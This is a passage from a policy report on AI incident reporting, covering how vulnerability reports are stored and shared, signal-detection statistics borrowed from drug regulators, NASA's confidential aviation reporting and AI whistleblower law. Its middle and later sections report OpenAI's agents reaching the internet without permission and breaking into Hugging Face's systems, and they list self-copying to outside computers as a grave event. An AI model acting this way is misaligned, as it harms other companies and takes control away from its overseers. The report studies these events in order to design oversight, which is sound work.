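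*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's own total of fixes is higher, possibly because it includes every fix Anthropic knows has landed, while details appear in the ledger only later. By either count, well over 4,000 reported findings had no known fix.

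Someone who stole these findings would not get 4,000 working break-in methods. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, assessed 34 reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Garrity attributes to Anthropic. But those flaws were public and often had a fix, so the figure is a poor guide to what a thief could do with secret ones.

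Secrecy also protects less if other people can find the same flaws. Anthropic's count of duplicates, which rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, doesn't measure this, because *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Garrity took the rise as a sign that others were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Findings that match an issue somebody else already knew about count as withdrawn, a category that grew by 174 over the same period and also includes retractions. The rate of rediscovery therefore can't be worked out from the ledger, but it is probably much lower than Garrity suggests.

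A thief could learn almost nothing from the ledger. For each finding, Anthropic writes a document that includes the project's name, the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. It then runs the document through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the code, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match. The ledger shows only the code and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainers. Anthropic then adds severity ratings, and names the project when the private disclosure period ends. Anthropic, the six security firms that check its findings, and the maintainers hold the sensitive details.

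Almost none of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's collection have to be reported to ENISA, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires reports only of those that malicious actors have exploited. The EU's collection should therefore be far smaller than Anthropic's, but a larger share of it will be exploitable in practice.

### Splitting reports and copying them

Authorities can distribute reports among several offices either by splitting the collection, so that each office holds different reports, or by copying it, so that every office holds the same ones. These two methods have opposite effects on security.

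Suppose that each office has a 1% chance of a leak in any year and that leaks happen independently. If 28 offices hold the same report, the chance that all of them keep it safe for a year is 0.99^28, or about 75%, so the report has about a 25% chance of leaking from at least one of them. The table applies this to an invented collection of 2,800 reports, assuming that a breach exposes everything in the office.

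| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Reports exposed by one breach | Average number exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office holds all the reports | 1% | 2,800 | 28 |
| 28 offices hold 100 different reports each | 25% | 100 | 28 |
| 28 offices each hold all the reports | 25% | 2,800 | 687 |

Splitting the reports among offices leaves the average report no safer than storing them all in one place. It replaces a small chance of a disastrous leak with a larger chance of a minor one. Copying every report to all 28 offices makes a disastrous leak more likely, because a breach at any office can expose the whole collection.

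Real offices would not all be equally secure. If small national authorities were three times as likely to suffer a breach as one well-funded central office, splitting the reports among them would expose an average of 84 reports a year instead of 28, though each breach would still expose at most 100. But a central collection is a more attractive target, so its risk might be higher than 1%.

Leaks may not be independent either. If all 28 offices used the same remote-access product, a single flaw like the one at CISA could let attackers into all of them in the same week. The split collection would then be no better protected than a central one, so separate offices need different defences.

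The risk of a leak also depends on how long the flaw stays unfixed. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw 30 days after reporting it, the chance of a leak in that time is about 2.3% with 28 holders and less than 0.1% with one. This difference is the best argument for letting a CSIRT wait before forwarding the most dangerous details.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most reports are copied to authorities in several countries, because most products are sold in many countries. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, reports are mostly divided among national authorities, although the Commission must also be notified of each one. With two bodies holding it, a report would have about a 2% chance of leaking each year under the same assumptions. A breach at the Commission could expose incidents from all 27 countries, and the amount of detail exposed would depend largely on whether national authorities send it full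 reports or short notices.

A portal can pass reports on without storing them centrally, and the European Commission says its proposed single entry point could work this way. An intruder could still read reports as they passed through, but would not find an archive of old ones.

### What each safeguard costs

Collecting less is the most reliable protection, because material that an authority never received cannot be stolen from it. For example, a report to an AI authority could state that a user obtained instructions for a toxin from a public chatbot, but omit the instructions and the prompts that produced them. The authority could not then judge whether the instructions would have worked or whether other models had the same weakness. It could instead send experts to read the material at the developer's premises, as OpenAI's outside investigators did. This avoids making a copy, but it takes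 longer and the developer controls the conditions in which the experts work.

Delaying technical detail does little harm when a fix is close. The European system's 24-hour warning shows that an authority can start work with a few facts. But a flaw in an AI system may never be fixed, or one developer may fix it while others do not. An AI authority would therefore need a different test for sharing details, such as whether the recipient could use them to protect anyone. Other developers often could, by checking whether the same wording gets round their own safeguards, while most national regulators could not.

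Authorities can also keep technical details apart from the main record. Analysts would search a database of dates, models and types of harm, and only a few named people could open a separate file with the dangerous material. However, this separation could cause analysts to miss connections between incidents. If Belgium and Portugal each had a sealed file containing the same wording, nobody might notice the match. They could compare hash codes without opening the files, but this would find only exact copies, because changing a single character produces a completely different code. Distributed data networks can miss connections in the same way.

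Encryption costs less by comparison and worked reasonably well at CISA, if the agency was right that the intruder couldn't reach the keys. It protects the contents of a stolen database, but analysts have to decrypt reports to read them, so an intruder who takes over an analyst's account can read them too. Encryption also makes searching across reports slower or more complicated, and someone has to manage the keys.

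Deleting records reduces how much a future breach can expose, but it also hinders analysis, because an old incident may become important when a similar one happens years later. A reasonable compromise for software flaws is to delete the attack details soon after users have installed the fix and keep a summary. An authority should be stricter with hazardous outputs from an AI model, because they stay dangerous and are seldom needed after the first assessment.

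Hash codes could make it safer to leave the full report with the developer. A developer would send the authority a code on the day it wrote its internal report and hand over the report only if the authority asked. The authority could then check that nobody had rewritten it since. The code would not show whether the original was honest or complete, and it would be useless if the developer lost or destroyed the report.

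Legal confidentiality restrains officials, litigants and journalists, but it doesn't prevent theft. Laws can exempt reports from public records requests, as California's AI law does, or limit how other agencies use them. These rules don't delay warnings, and they may persuade companies to write more candidly. But they prevent outsiders from checking whether the system works, as the Hugging Face case showed. Publishing the number of reports and disclosing any breaches of the database would restore some of that scrutiny without revealing vulnerabilities.

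## Finding early signals in pooled or separate reports

Every office that holds a copy of a report adds to the risk of a leak, but an office with more reports may notice sooner that several incidents have the same cause. A simple probability model shows how large this advantage could be, and drug regulators have seen for decades how large it is in practice.

### Waiting for the third report

Suppose pharmacies across the EU use the prescription assistant that misreads units, and an authority starts investigating once it has three similar reports. An office that receives every report would start after the third. If each report instead goes at random to one of two authorities that do not share reports, it could take as many as five before either starts, because the first four might split evenly.

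| Authorities that do not share reports | Average number of reports before one authority has three | Number of reports in the unluckiest case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 27 | 17.4 | 55 |

If pharmacies reported one such overdose a month, a single office would start investigating in the third month. With 27 separate offices, the first investigation would start after nearly a year and a half on average.

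This calculation is a version of the birthday problem, which asks how many people must enter a room before two of them share a birthday. Here the authorities take the place of dates, and three reports have to coincide instead of two. Schulte-Geers (2014), in *On (Multi)-Collision Times*, sets out a general formula that also allows for unequal shares. If there are m authorities, authority i receives a share pᵢ of the reports, and an alarm needs r reports, the average number of reports before the first alarm is

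E = ∫₀^∞ F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₘ(t) dt

where Fᵢ(t) = e^(−pᵢt) × [1 + pᵢt + (pᵢt)²/2! + … + (pᵢt)^(r−1)/(r−1)!].

We can see why this works by supposing that reports arrive at random, one a day on average. Fᵢ(t) is the probability that authority i still has fewer than r reports after t days. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that no authority has reached r by then, and integrating over all t gives the average number of days until one does. Since one report arrives per day on average, this is also the average number of reports needed.

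When two authorities are equally likely to receive each report, it takes an average of exactly 4.125 reports for one of them to have three. The probability that this happens with the third report is one quarter, and it is three eighths for each of the fourth and fifth.

The formula assumes that each report goes to one authority, independently of where earlier reports went. The example also assumes no duplicates and that officials always recognise similar reports. Schulte-Geers proves that equal shares are the slowest case. If one of the 27 authorities received half of all reports and the others divided the rest equally, the average would fall from 17.4 reports to about 6. Real incidents also cluster, so if the company sold its assistant first in Portugal, the Portuguese authority would probably receive the first three reports anyway, and pooling would gain nothing.

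Separate authorities could also act on less evidence. If each of the 27 investigated after two similar reports, the first investigation would begin after an average of 7.2 reports across all of them. But two similar reports are more likely to be a coincidence, so the authorities would investigate more false alarms.

### The proportional reporting ratio

A fixed threshold of, say, three reports is too crude for a large database, where a popular product will get three reports of almost any problem. Drug regulators therefore check whether a problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product. EMA uses the proportional reporting ratio for this, and the Netherlands uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, according to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*.

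Suppose an AI authority has 200 reports on one model, 12 of which mention the model accessing a system without authorisation. It also has 3,000 reports on all other models, 30 of which mention unauthorised access. The shares are 6% and 1%, so the ratio is 6.

A high ratio can arise by chance when there are few reports. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) used a rule that required at least three reports of the reaction and a ratio whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1. In the AI example, the interval runs from about 3.1 to 11.5, so the model would trigger an alert.

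Duplicates can create a false alert or exaggerate a true one. If six of the 12 reports are duplicates, the model has six distinct reports of unauthorised access out of 194, and the ratio falls to about 3.1. This would still trigger an alert, because the interval starts at about 1.3. If nine are duplicates, only three distinct reports remain, the ratio is 1.6 and the interval starts well below 1, so the alert would have been false.

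Dividing the reports has the opposite effect. If six authorities each held a sixth of the original database, each would have two of the 12 reports. The ratio would still be 6 in every office, but none would reach the minimum of three reports.

The ratio compares reports with other reports, so analysts can calculate it without knowing how many people use a model. But unrelated reports can easily distort it. If 400 users complained about the same model's tone of voice, the 12 reports would be out of 600, and the ratio would drop to 2 even though the model was no safer. A high ratio doesn't measure risk either, as the FDA found when doctors reported many cases of bleeding on dabigatran.

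### Matching duplicate records

Pooling makes duplicates more common, because two national authorities may each send in the same case. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* cites an estimate that 2.5% of the reports VigiBase received from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates. The share was 5% among reports of deaths and 11% among cases from published articles, which many organisations read and report. The estimate covers only the half of the reports that contained enough information to check for duplicates.

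A database of 36 million reports contains about 650 trillion possible pairs, far too many for people to compare. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the software that looks for duplicate reports in VigiBase. The software scores only pairs that share at least one active substance and at least one broad type of reaction.

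The software gives two reports more points for matching on something rare. If both mention paracetamol, that means little, but if both mention an unusual heart drug, they may well describe the same patient. Mismatches lower the score, and missing information leaves it unchanged. The software also compares ages, sexes and dates, including dates in the free text, and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. If the weighted total passes a threshold, it flags the pair as a suspected duplicate.

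A doctor examined 100 flagged pairs for each type of product to measure accuracy. The researchers also checked how many known duplicate pairs the software found. Most of these known pairs came from American, British, Dutch and Spanish organisations.

| | Old software, drugs | New software, drugs | New software, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs that were duplicates | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Known duplicates found | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

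Even the new software is wrong about nearly half the pairs of drug reports it flags as duplicates, so deleting flagged reports automatically would destroy evidence. As a rough illustration, suppose software with the same accuracy flagged six of the 12 reports of unauthorised access. About three of the six would describe separate events, so deleting all six would reduce the ratio to 3.1 instead of the correct figure of about 4.6.

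The old software made this mistake on a large scale. It measured rarity from worldwide figures, so it flagged reports from an African country as duplicates when they mentioned drugs that were common there but rare elsewhere. In one such country it would have removed 5,679 of 19,042 reports, or 30%. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates. The new version, which uses each country's own figures, would have removed 286. Fifteen pairs are a small sample, but the example shows how a central office can discard a country's reports because it does not know what is normal there.

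National centres can often match duplicates better because they have details that VigiBase lacks. Barrett and colleagues note that even a person could not recognise some of the known duplicates from the anonymised versions. The privacy protections that make pooling safer also make duplicates harder to find.

AI incident reports could include exact times, model versions and account numbers, which would make duplicates easier to identify. But a faulty update might cause the same failure for thousands of users on the same morning, and their separate reports would look like duplicates. Vaccination campaigns cause a similar problem, because many people of the same age receive the same vaccine on the same day.

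The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, already has to handle multiple reports of the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links each new report to related incidents in the collection. The database also has a category for "variants", which are new events with similar causes and harms to an earlier one. Software that searches for similar descriptions could easily mistake variants for duplicates, which would make a pattern of failures look like a single failure.

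### How early statistics reveal drug dangers

EMA tested its rule on 191 products by checking when the rule would have raised an alert in the EU's database between September 2003 and March 2007. During that time, regulators and companies added 405 medically important reactions to the products' official descriptions.

| Result | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio gave an alert before anyone raised the problem by other means | 217 | 54% |
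| The ratio gave an alert afterwards | 79 | 20% |
| The ratio gave no alert during the study | 109 | 27% |

When the ratio flagged a danger earlier, it did so by an average of 2.45 years. Staff would have had to assess 1,561 alerts, or 7.2 for every danger it would have revealed sooner. That seems worthwhile for a regulator with enough staff. But the test was retrospective, and an alert in 2004 would have helped patients only if somebody had investigated it and reached the right conclusion. EMA concluded that the statistics should supplement other methods rather than replace them.

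Follow-up is often missing. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, found 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had published on the basis of such ratios, but found no detailed study testing any of them. These were academic publications, so regulators may have checked some without publishing the results. Still, a country that pools its AI reports without paying for investigators could end up with a similar list of untested suspicions.

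PROTECT, a European research project described in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, found that the choice of ratio matters little. The choice of threshold matters more, because a lower threshold gives earlier alerts but also more of them. PROTECT also found that analysts get better results if they calculate separate figures for patients of different ages and from different countries. A pooled database therefore needs to record where each report came from.

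A report's country of origin can be useful evidence. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* describes a scoring system for VigiBase that combines the ratio with how complete and recent the reports are and how many places they come from. A rash reported from six countries is less likely than one reported from a single country to be the result of one bad batch or one doctor who reports unusually often. Only an office with reports from all six countries can take this into account.

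### National and international databases

There is little evidence on whether national or international databases reveal dangers first. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* notes that comparisons between databases remain scarce. The most direct test is Farquhar's *Change-Point Detection Complements Disproportionality Analysis for Emerging Adverse Events in Established Drugs*, which looked for sudden changes in Australian and American reports about known drug dangers.

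Combining the two countries' data revealed the dangers a median of two years earlier than the Australian data alone. The gain was almost four years for weaker signals and one year for stronger ones. But the combined data were no faster than the American data alone. In 27 of 31 cases, both revealed the danger in the same quarter. Farquhar therefore attributes the benefit to access to the larger database rather than to pooling itself.

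The exception, heart inflammation caused by the antipsychotic clozapine, supports this explanation. Australia had almost as many reports of it as the United States (2,466 compared with 2,577), and the timing of the alarm in the combined data followed the Australian data. The test covers only dangers on which the Australian regulator had already acted, so it provides little evidence about dangers that nobody has found.

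The result suggests that small countries gain a lot from pooling and large ones much less, which could make large countries reluctant to contribute. But pooling helps all countries, including large ones, when cases are rare everywhere. For example, *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* studied bleeding in patients who took both a cancer drug and a blood thinner. Few people take both, so no single country would have had enough informative reports.

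In the EU, the central agency, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), has found a growing share of drug safety signals. In *Evaluation of Safety Signal Management in Europe*, Serdarevic, Karimi and Verhamme counted 528 new signals that reached EMA's safety committee between March 2016 and February 2024. National authorities identified 23% of them and EMA 14%. Over time, the national share fell from 36% to 17%, while EMA's rose from 10% to 23%.

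This is consistent with EMA having benefited from the 2017 switch to central filing, but it does not show that anyone found dangers sooner. National authorities may also have reduced their own searches, expecting EMA to do the work. The remaining 63% of signals came from drug companies and other sources, including some not specified in the committee's reports, so the comparison leaves out most signals.

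### Two vaccine alarms

In August 2010, regulators in Sweden and Finland announced that they were investigating cases of narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleepiness, in children and teenagers. The patients had received Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 pandemic swine flu. Finland suspended the vaccine that month, and the European Medicines Agency opened a review within days. A Finnish study later found that vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 were about 13 times as likely to develop narcolepsy as unvaccinated ones.

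The alarm about narcolepsy after Pandemrix vaccination came from two small countries, even though around 30 million people in Europe received the vaccine and the EU already had a central database of side effects. Both countries had vaccinated a large share of their young people, and narcolepsy is so rare in children that a specialist would notice several new cases. It can also take years to diagnose, so countries with less vaccination or slower diagnosis had few cases to report. Separate authorities are at the smallest disadvantage when cases are concentrated in a few places, as they were here.

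Pooled reports helped American officials spot a possible rare side effect of the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine in April 2021. By 13 April, doctors had reported six women aged 18 to 48 with blood clots in the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so there was roughly one case for every 1.1 million doses. A state that had given a million doses would probably have seen one case or none. Federal officials could see all six because the reports went into one national database, and that day they recommended pausing the vaccinations.

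Six cases in the pooled American reports were enough to raise the alarm quickly, partly because the combination of clots and low platelets was so unusual. Officials also knew what to look for, because European doctors and national regulators had separately found the same combination a month earlier in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a similar technology.

Neither case is a clean test of pooling, because Finland and Sweden each pooled reports nationally and nobody knows when a better search of the EU database would have revealed the narcolepsy cases. Still, the two alarms fit the earlier calculation, in which pooling matters most when cases are spread thinly.

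### Several readers of the same reports

A central office can make a mistake that nobody else can correct. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed a similar problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), a paper on how organisations should choose projects. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one of several people approves it, whereas in a hierarchy people at every level must approve it. A polyarchy accepts more good projects but also more bad ones.

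The same reasoning applies to offices that look for dangers in incident reports. Suppose 1,000 patterns appear in the reports each year, of which 10 are real dangers and 990 are harmless. A reader recognises a real danger 60% of the time and mistakes a harmless pattern for a danger 5% of the time. The table compares one reader with three independent readers, and includes a majority vote as a compromise.

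| When an alarm is raised | Real dangers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reader sees a danger | 6.0 | 50 | 1 in 9 |
| Any of three readers sees a danger | 9.4 | 141 | 1 in 16 |
| At least two of three see a danger | 6.5 | 7 | 1 in 2 |
| All three see a danger | 2.2 | 0.1 | Nearly all |

Using three readers instead of one, and counting an alarm from any of them, would find 3.4 more real dangers a year but raise about 92 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a danger is more than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is higher once the extra readers' pay is included. That is almost certainly true for a model that helps people make weapons, but probably not for a chatbot that gives wrong opening hours.

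The calculation assumes that each office can read all the reports. If three offices each hold a third of them, each will recognise fewer dangers. Once an office's chance of recognising a danger falls below about 26%, the three together find fewer dangers than one office that holds all the reports. Sah and Stiglitz's argument therefore supports having several offices read a shared database more than it supports dividing the database.

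It also assumes that readers make different mistakes. Three offices that run the same ratio on the same data will miss the same dangers. The Dutch drug-safety centre, Lareb, has traditionally used a different method. Its assessors, mostly doctors and pharmacists, read incoming reports one by one and bring suspicious cases to a weekly meeting, according to *A prediction model‐based algorithm for computer‐assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions*. A good assessor can spot a danger from a single well-documented case, which is not possible with the ratio.

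Academic researchers could also look for early signals if they had access to the reports. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) points out that researchers can obtain only total counts from EudraVigilance and VigiBase, which limits their comparisons. The American database is more open. Wider access to AI reports would raise the security problems already discussed, though removing dangerous technical details would make a database safer to share.

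### What public AI incident data can show

Researchers have begun to search AI incident data for patterns, but mostly in collections of news stories. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of these collections in May 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905. Anyone can submit an incident to either, but the two databases record different information, so merging them would take work beyond removing duplicates.

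*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which uses the AI Incident Database to study who takes responsibility after AI causes harm, notes that both collections rely mainly on the general and trade press. A ratio calculated from these collections would partly measure what journalists find interesting. A little-known hiring program may reject people for years without attracting the press attention that a famous chatbot's mistakes get.

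Entries are also hard to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that some items in this kind of data combine several events or describe a weakness that might cause harm, rather than recording a single incident. It adds that even an inflated count is probably a reasonable lower limit for most types of harm, because so many harms go unreported. The data are therefore useful for showing that a problem exists, but not that it is growing.

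*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used public incidents to map who and what had caused harm, but acknowledges that reporting bias limits this approach. Sidhu and colleagues, who call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent", list other studies that looked for common types of harm or compared the risks developers expected with what happened. They also describe an attempt to have language models suggest causes from incident reports. Classifying past incidents is a necessary first step, but this research does not establish how early a danger could have been recognised.

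Broad categories can also hide the cause of an incident. Two self-driving car crashes may involve the same type of injury and the same general technical fault, even though they happened in different surroundings and the software misunderstood different things. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses such a pair to argue that reports need more context. It also points out that developers can study detailed records of their own systems, but outsiders cannot while those records stay inside the company.

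### Why AI is harder to monitor than drugs

An AI authority would usually not know how much people use each model. The proportional reporting ratio works without this information, but investigators would need it to decide what an alert meant. Twelve cases of unauthorised access would be alarming in a thousand tasks, but much less so in a billion. Drug regulators can use insurers' records to find out how many people took a drug. AI developers hold most of the usage figures, and an authority could require them to submit monthly totals for each model.

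Models also change much faster than drugs. A medicine may keep the same formula for decades, so a ratio that gives an alert after three years is still useful, but a developer may replace a model within months. If the 12 reports in the example were split evenly among six successive versions, no version would meet EMA's minimum. Counting all versions together would solve this but could hide a fault that appeared in only one of them. Analysts should count reports both by version and in total, so every report must state the exact version.

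A fault can also be harder to detect when products share a model, because reports about the other products can raise the rate in the comparison group. Suppose half of the 3,000 comparison reports concern products that other companies built on the same model, and that 6% of these also mention unauthorised access. The comparison group would then contain 105 such reports instead of 30, or 3.5%. The ratio would fall from 6 to 1.7, even though the fault was more widespread than it had seemed.

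Drug databases record the active substance as well as the brand, so analysts can count reports about all ibuprofen products together. AI incident reports would similarly need to name the underlying model. A hospital may not know which model its software uses, so the provider would have to supply that information. Without it, national authorities that each see a few products under different brand names would find it especially hard to recognise a shared cause.

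The statistics are even weaker when few companies develop advanced models, because one company's products may make up most of the database and leave little to compare them with. With so few developers, though, a small team can read every report closely, as Lareb's assessors do, and has less need for statistics. Ratios would be more useful for the many hiring, credit and medical programs, whose failures are more numerous and individually less dramatic.

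Nobody should wait for a second report of the gravest events. EMA keeps a list of serious conditions that its analysts examine whatever the statistics show. An AI authority could make a similar list that includes a model copying itself to an outside computer or breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If one report is enough, the formula gives an average of one report however many authorities there are, so pooling has no numerical advantage. The speed of the response then depends on whether the first official to read the report understands it and knows whom to warn.

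## Reports from victims, researchers, staff and the public

Most of the reporting duties described so far fall on the company whose product failed. Under these duties, officials receive a report only if the company notices the event, decides that the law covers it and accepts the consequences of reporting it.

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. California has since sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control days later, from Hugging Face, as a sign of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the state's use of OpenAI's own account against it already gives other developers a reason to disclose less.

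Other people often know about a failure and have less to lose by reporting it. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam that criminals carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. The victim of such a scam knows about it, while the developer whose model the criminals used may never find out.

### NASA's confidential reporting system

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to an accident on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way of warning pilots at other airlines. The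 FAA needed such reports, but it pays NASA to collect them because the FAA punishes pilots and NASA does not.

Suppose a pilot turns the wrong way while circling near an airport because a chart is misleading. The pilot reports this to NASA through an online or paper form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. If they think the chart is dangerous, they can immediately send the responsible office an alert that doesn't identify the pilot.

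The analysts also combine reports of the same event, so the pilot's account is merged with the controller's if the controller has also reported it. They may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. They then return the strip of the form with the pilot's name and the date as proof of filing, and erase that information from NASA's files. NASA destroys the original report after the analysis. The system is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards, so analysts can ask questions without keeping a list of names that somebody could later demand or steal.

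The strip matters if the FAA discovers the wrong turn by other means. It can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the mistake was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA the report within 10 days.

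NASA does not process reports of accidents or crimes. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the database, accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and crime reports go to the FAA and the Department of Justice.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so its alerts rely on persuasion. In 2023 an alert about a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting to land, led an FAA office to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the loop, and the office arranged a correction. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Neither of these small repairs required anyone to establish who was at fault.

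### Why ASRS reports cannot measure risk

By April 2026, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. More than half of those came from airline and air taxi pilots, and 3% from air traffic controllers. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database.

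Nobody can calculate accident risks from these numbers. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's air travel, and the drop does not show that each flight became safer. The FAA says that awareness of the system and willingness to use it differ between groups of staff. It advises against using the reports to determine trends but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

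The reports may also be inaccurate. NASA does not verify them, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns users. Comparisons with flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. The protection from penalties can also bias the reports, because a pilot who has broken a rule has a reason to file and to play down the mistake. The FAA thinks this is becoming rarer as staff gain confidence in the system.

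Benefits are hard to measure too. NASA says the reports considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distracting activities during critical phases of flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The best evidence that the system works is the long list of specific hazards that were corrected after an alert.

### Staff who see a danger first

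NASA's main incentive would mean little to most employees of AI companies, because they have no licence for a regulator to suspend. The threat to them comes from their employer. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

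California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes two levels of protection. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident. "Covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, can also report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

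The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates on their response to the employee who made the report, and inform the board every quarter. This could have helped at OpenAI, where the people handling the July outage either did not receive one team's observations from May or did not consider them important.

It is less clear that the law would have protected someone who took those observations outside the company. The agents had reached the internet without permission, but nobody was hurt. On the state's reading of SB 53, OpenAI therefore didn't have to report the incident, and an employee couldn't have complained that it had failed to. An employee could still have warned the attorney general of a catastrophic danger, but only if their job was covered and they had reasonable cause to believe that the danger could involve more than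 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that New York's existing whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a risk of significant harm to one person.

California's SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers who are contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often rely on them to test models for dangerous behaviour. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, though an employee who sues could win more. Fines for other violations of the law can reach $1 million. Federal whistleblower protection was only a proposal in August 2026.

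The law also sends related reports to different offices. A developer reports an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, while an employee who thinks the developer has hidden one will probably go to the attorney general. The two offices must compare records to tell whether the developer concealed anything. LawAI recommends that they work closely together and both acquire expertise in AI.

### California's public form

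California's emergency office, Cal OES, lets members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state has not published how many people have used the portal or what they reported.

Anyone can submit the form, but the same narrow legal definition of a critical safety incident applies to reports from victims and developers. Hugging Face could have submitted the form on 16 July, but the incident would not have met that definition as the state later interpreted it. Most victims would also struggle to tell whether a frontier model was involved, let alone whether its developer had lost control of it.

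Public reports are more useful when the recipient can act on a wide range of them. Drivers can report any safety problem with a car, tyre or child seat to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency uses the complaints to spot possible defects, open investigations and start recalls, so drivers do not need to know the cause.

Outsiders can also check the documents that developers publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not released risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Watchdogs cannot notice missing incident reports in the same way, because those reports are confidential.

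### Flaws that outside researchers find

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers often do not know whom to tell when they discover a flaw that affects several companies' chatbots, such as a prompt that gets them to explain how to build a weapon. The paper compared 12 existing reporting channels and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports. The table shows how much their forms vary.

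| Channel | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's security form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

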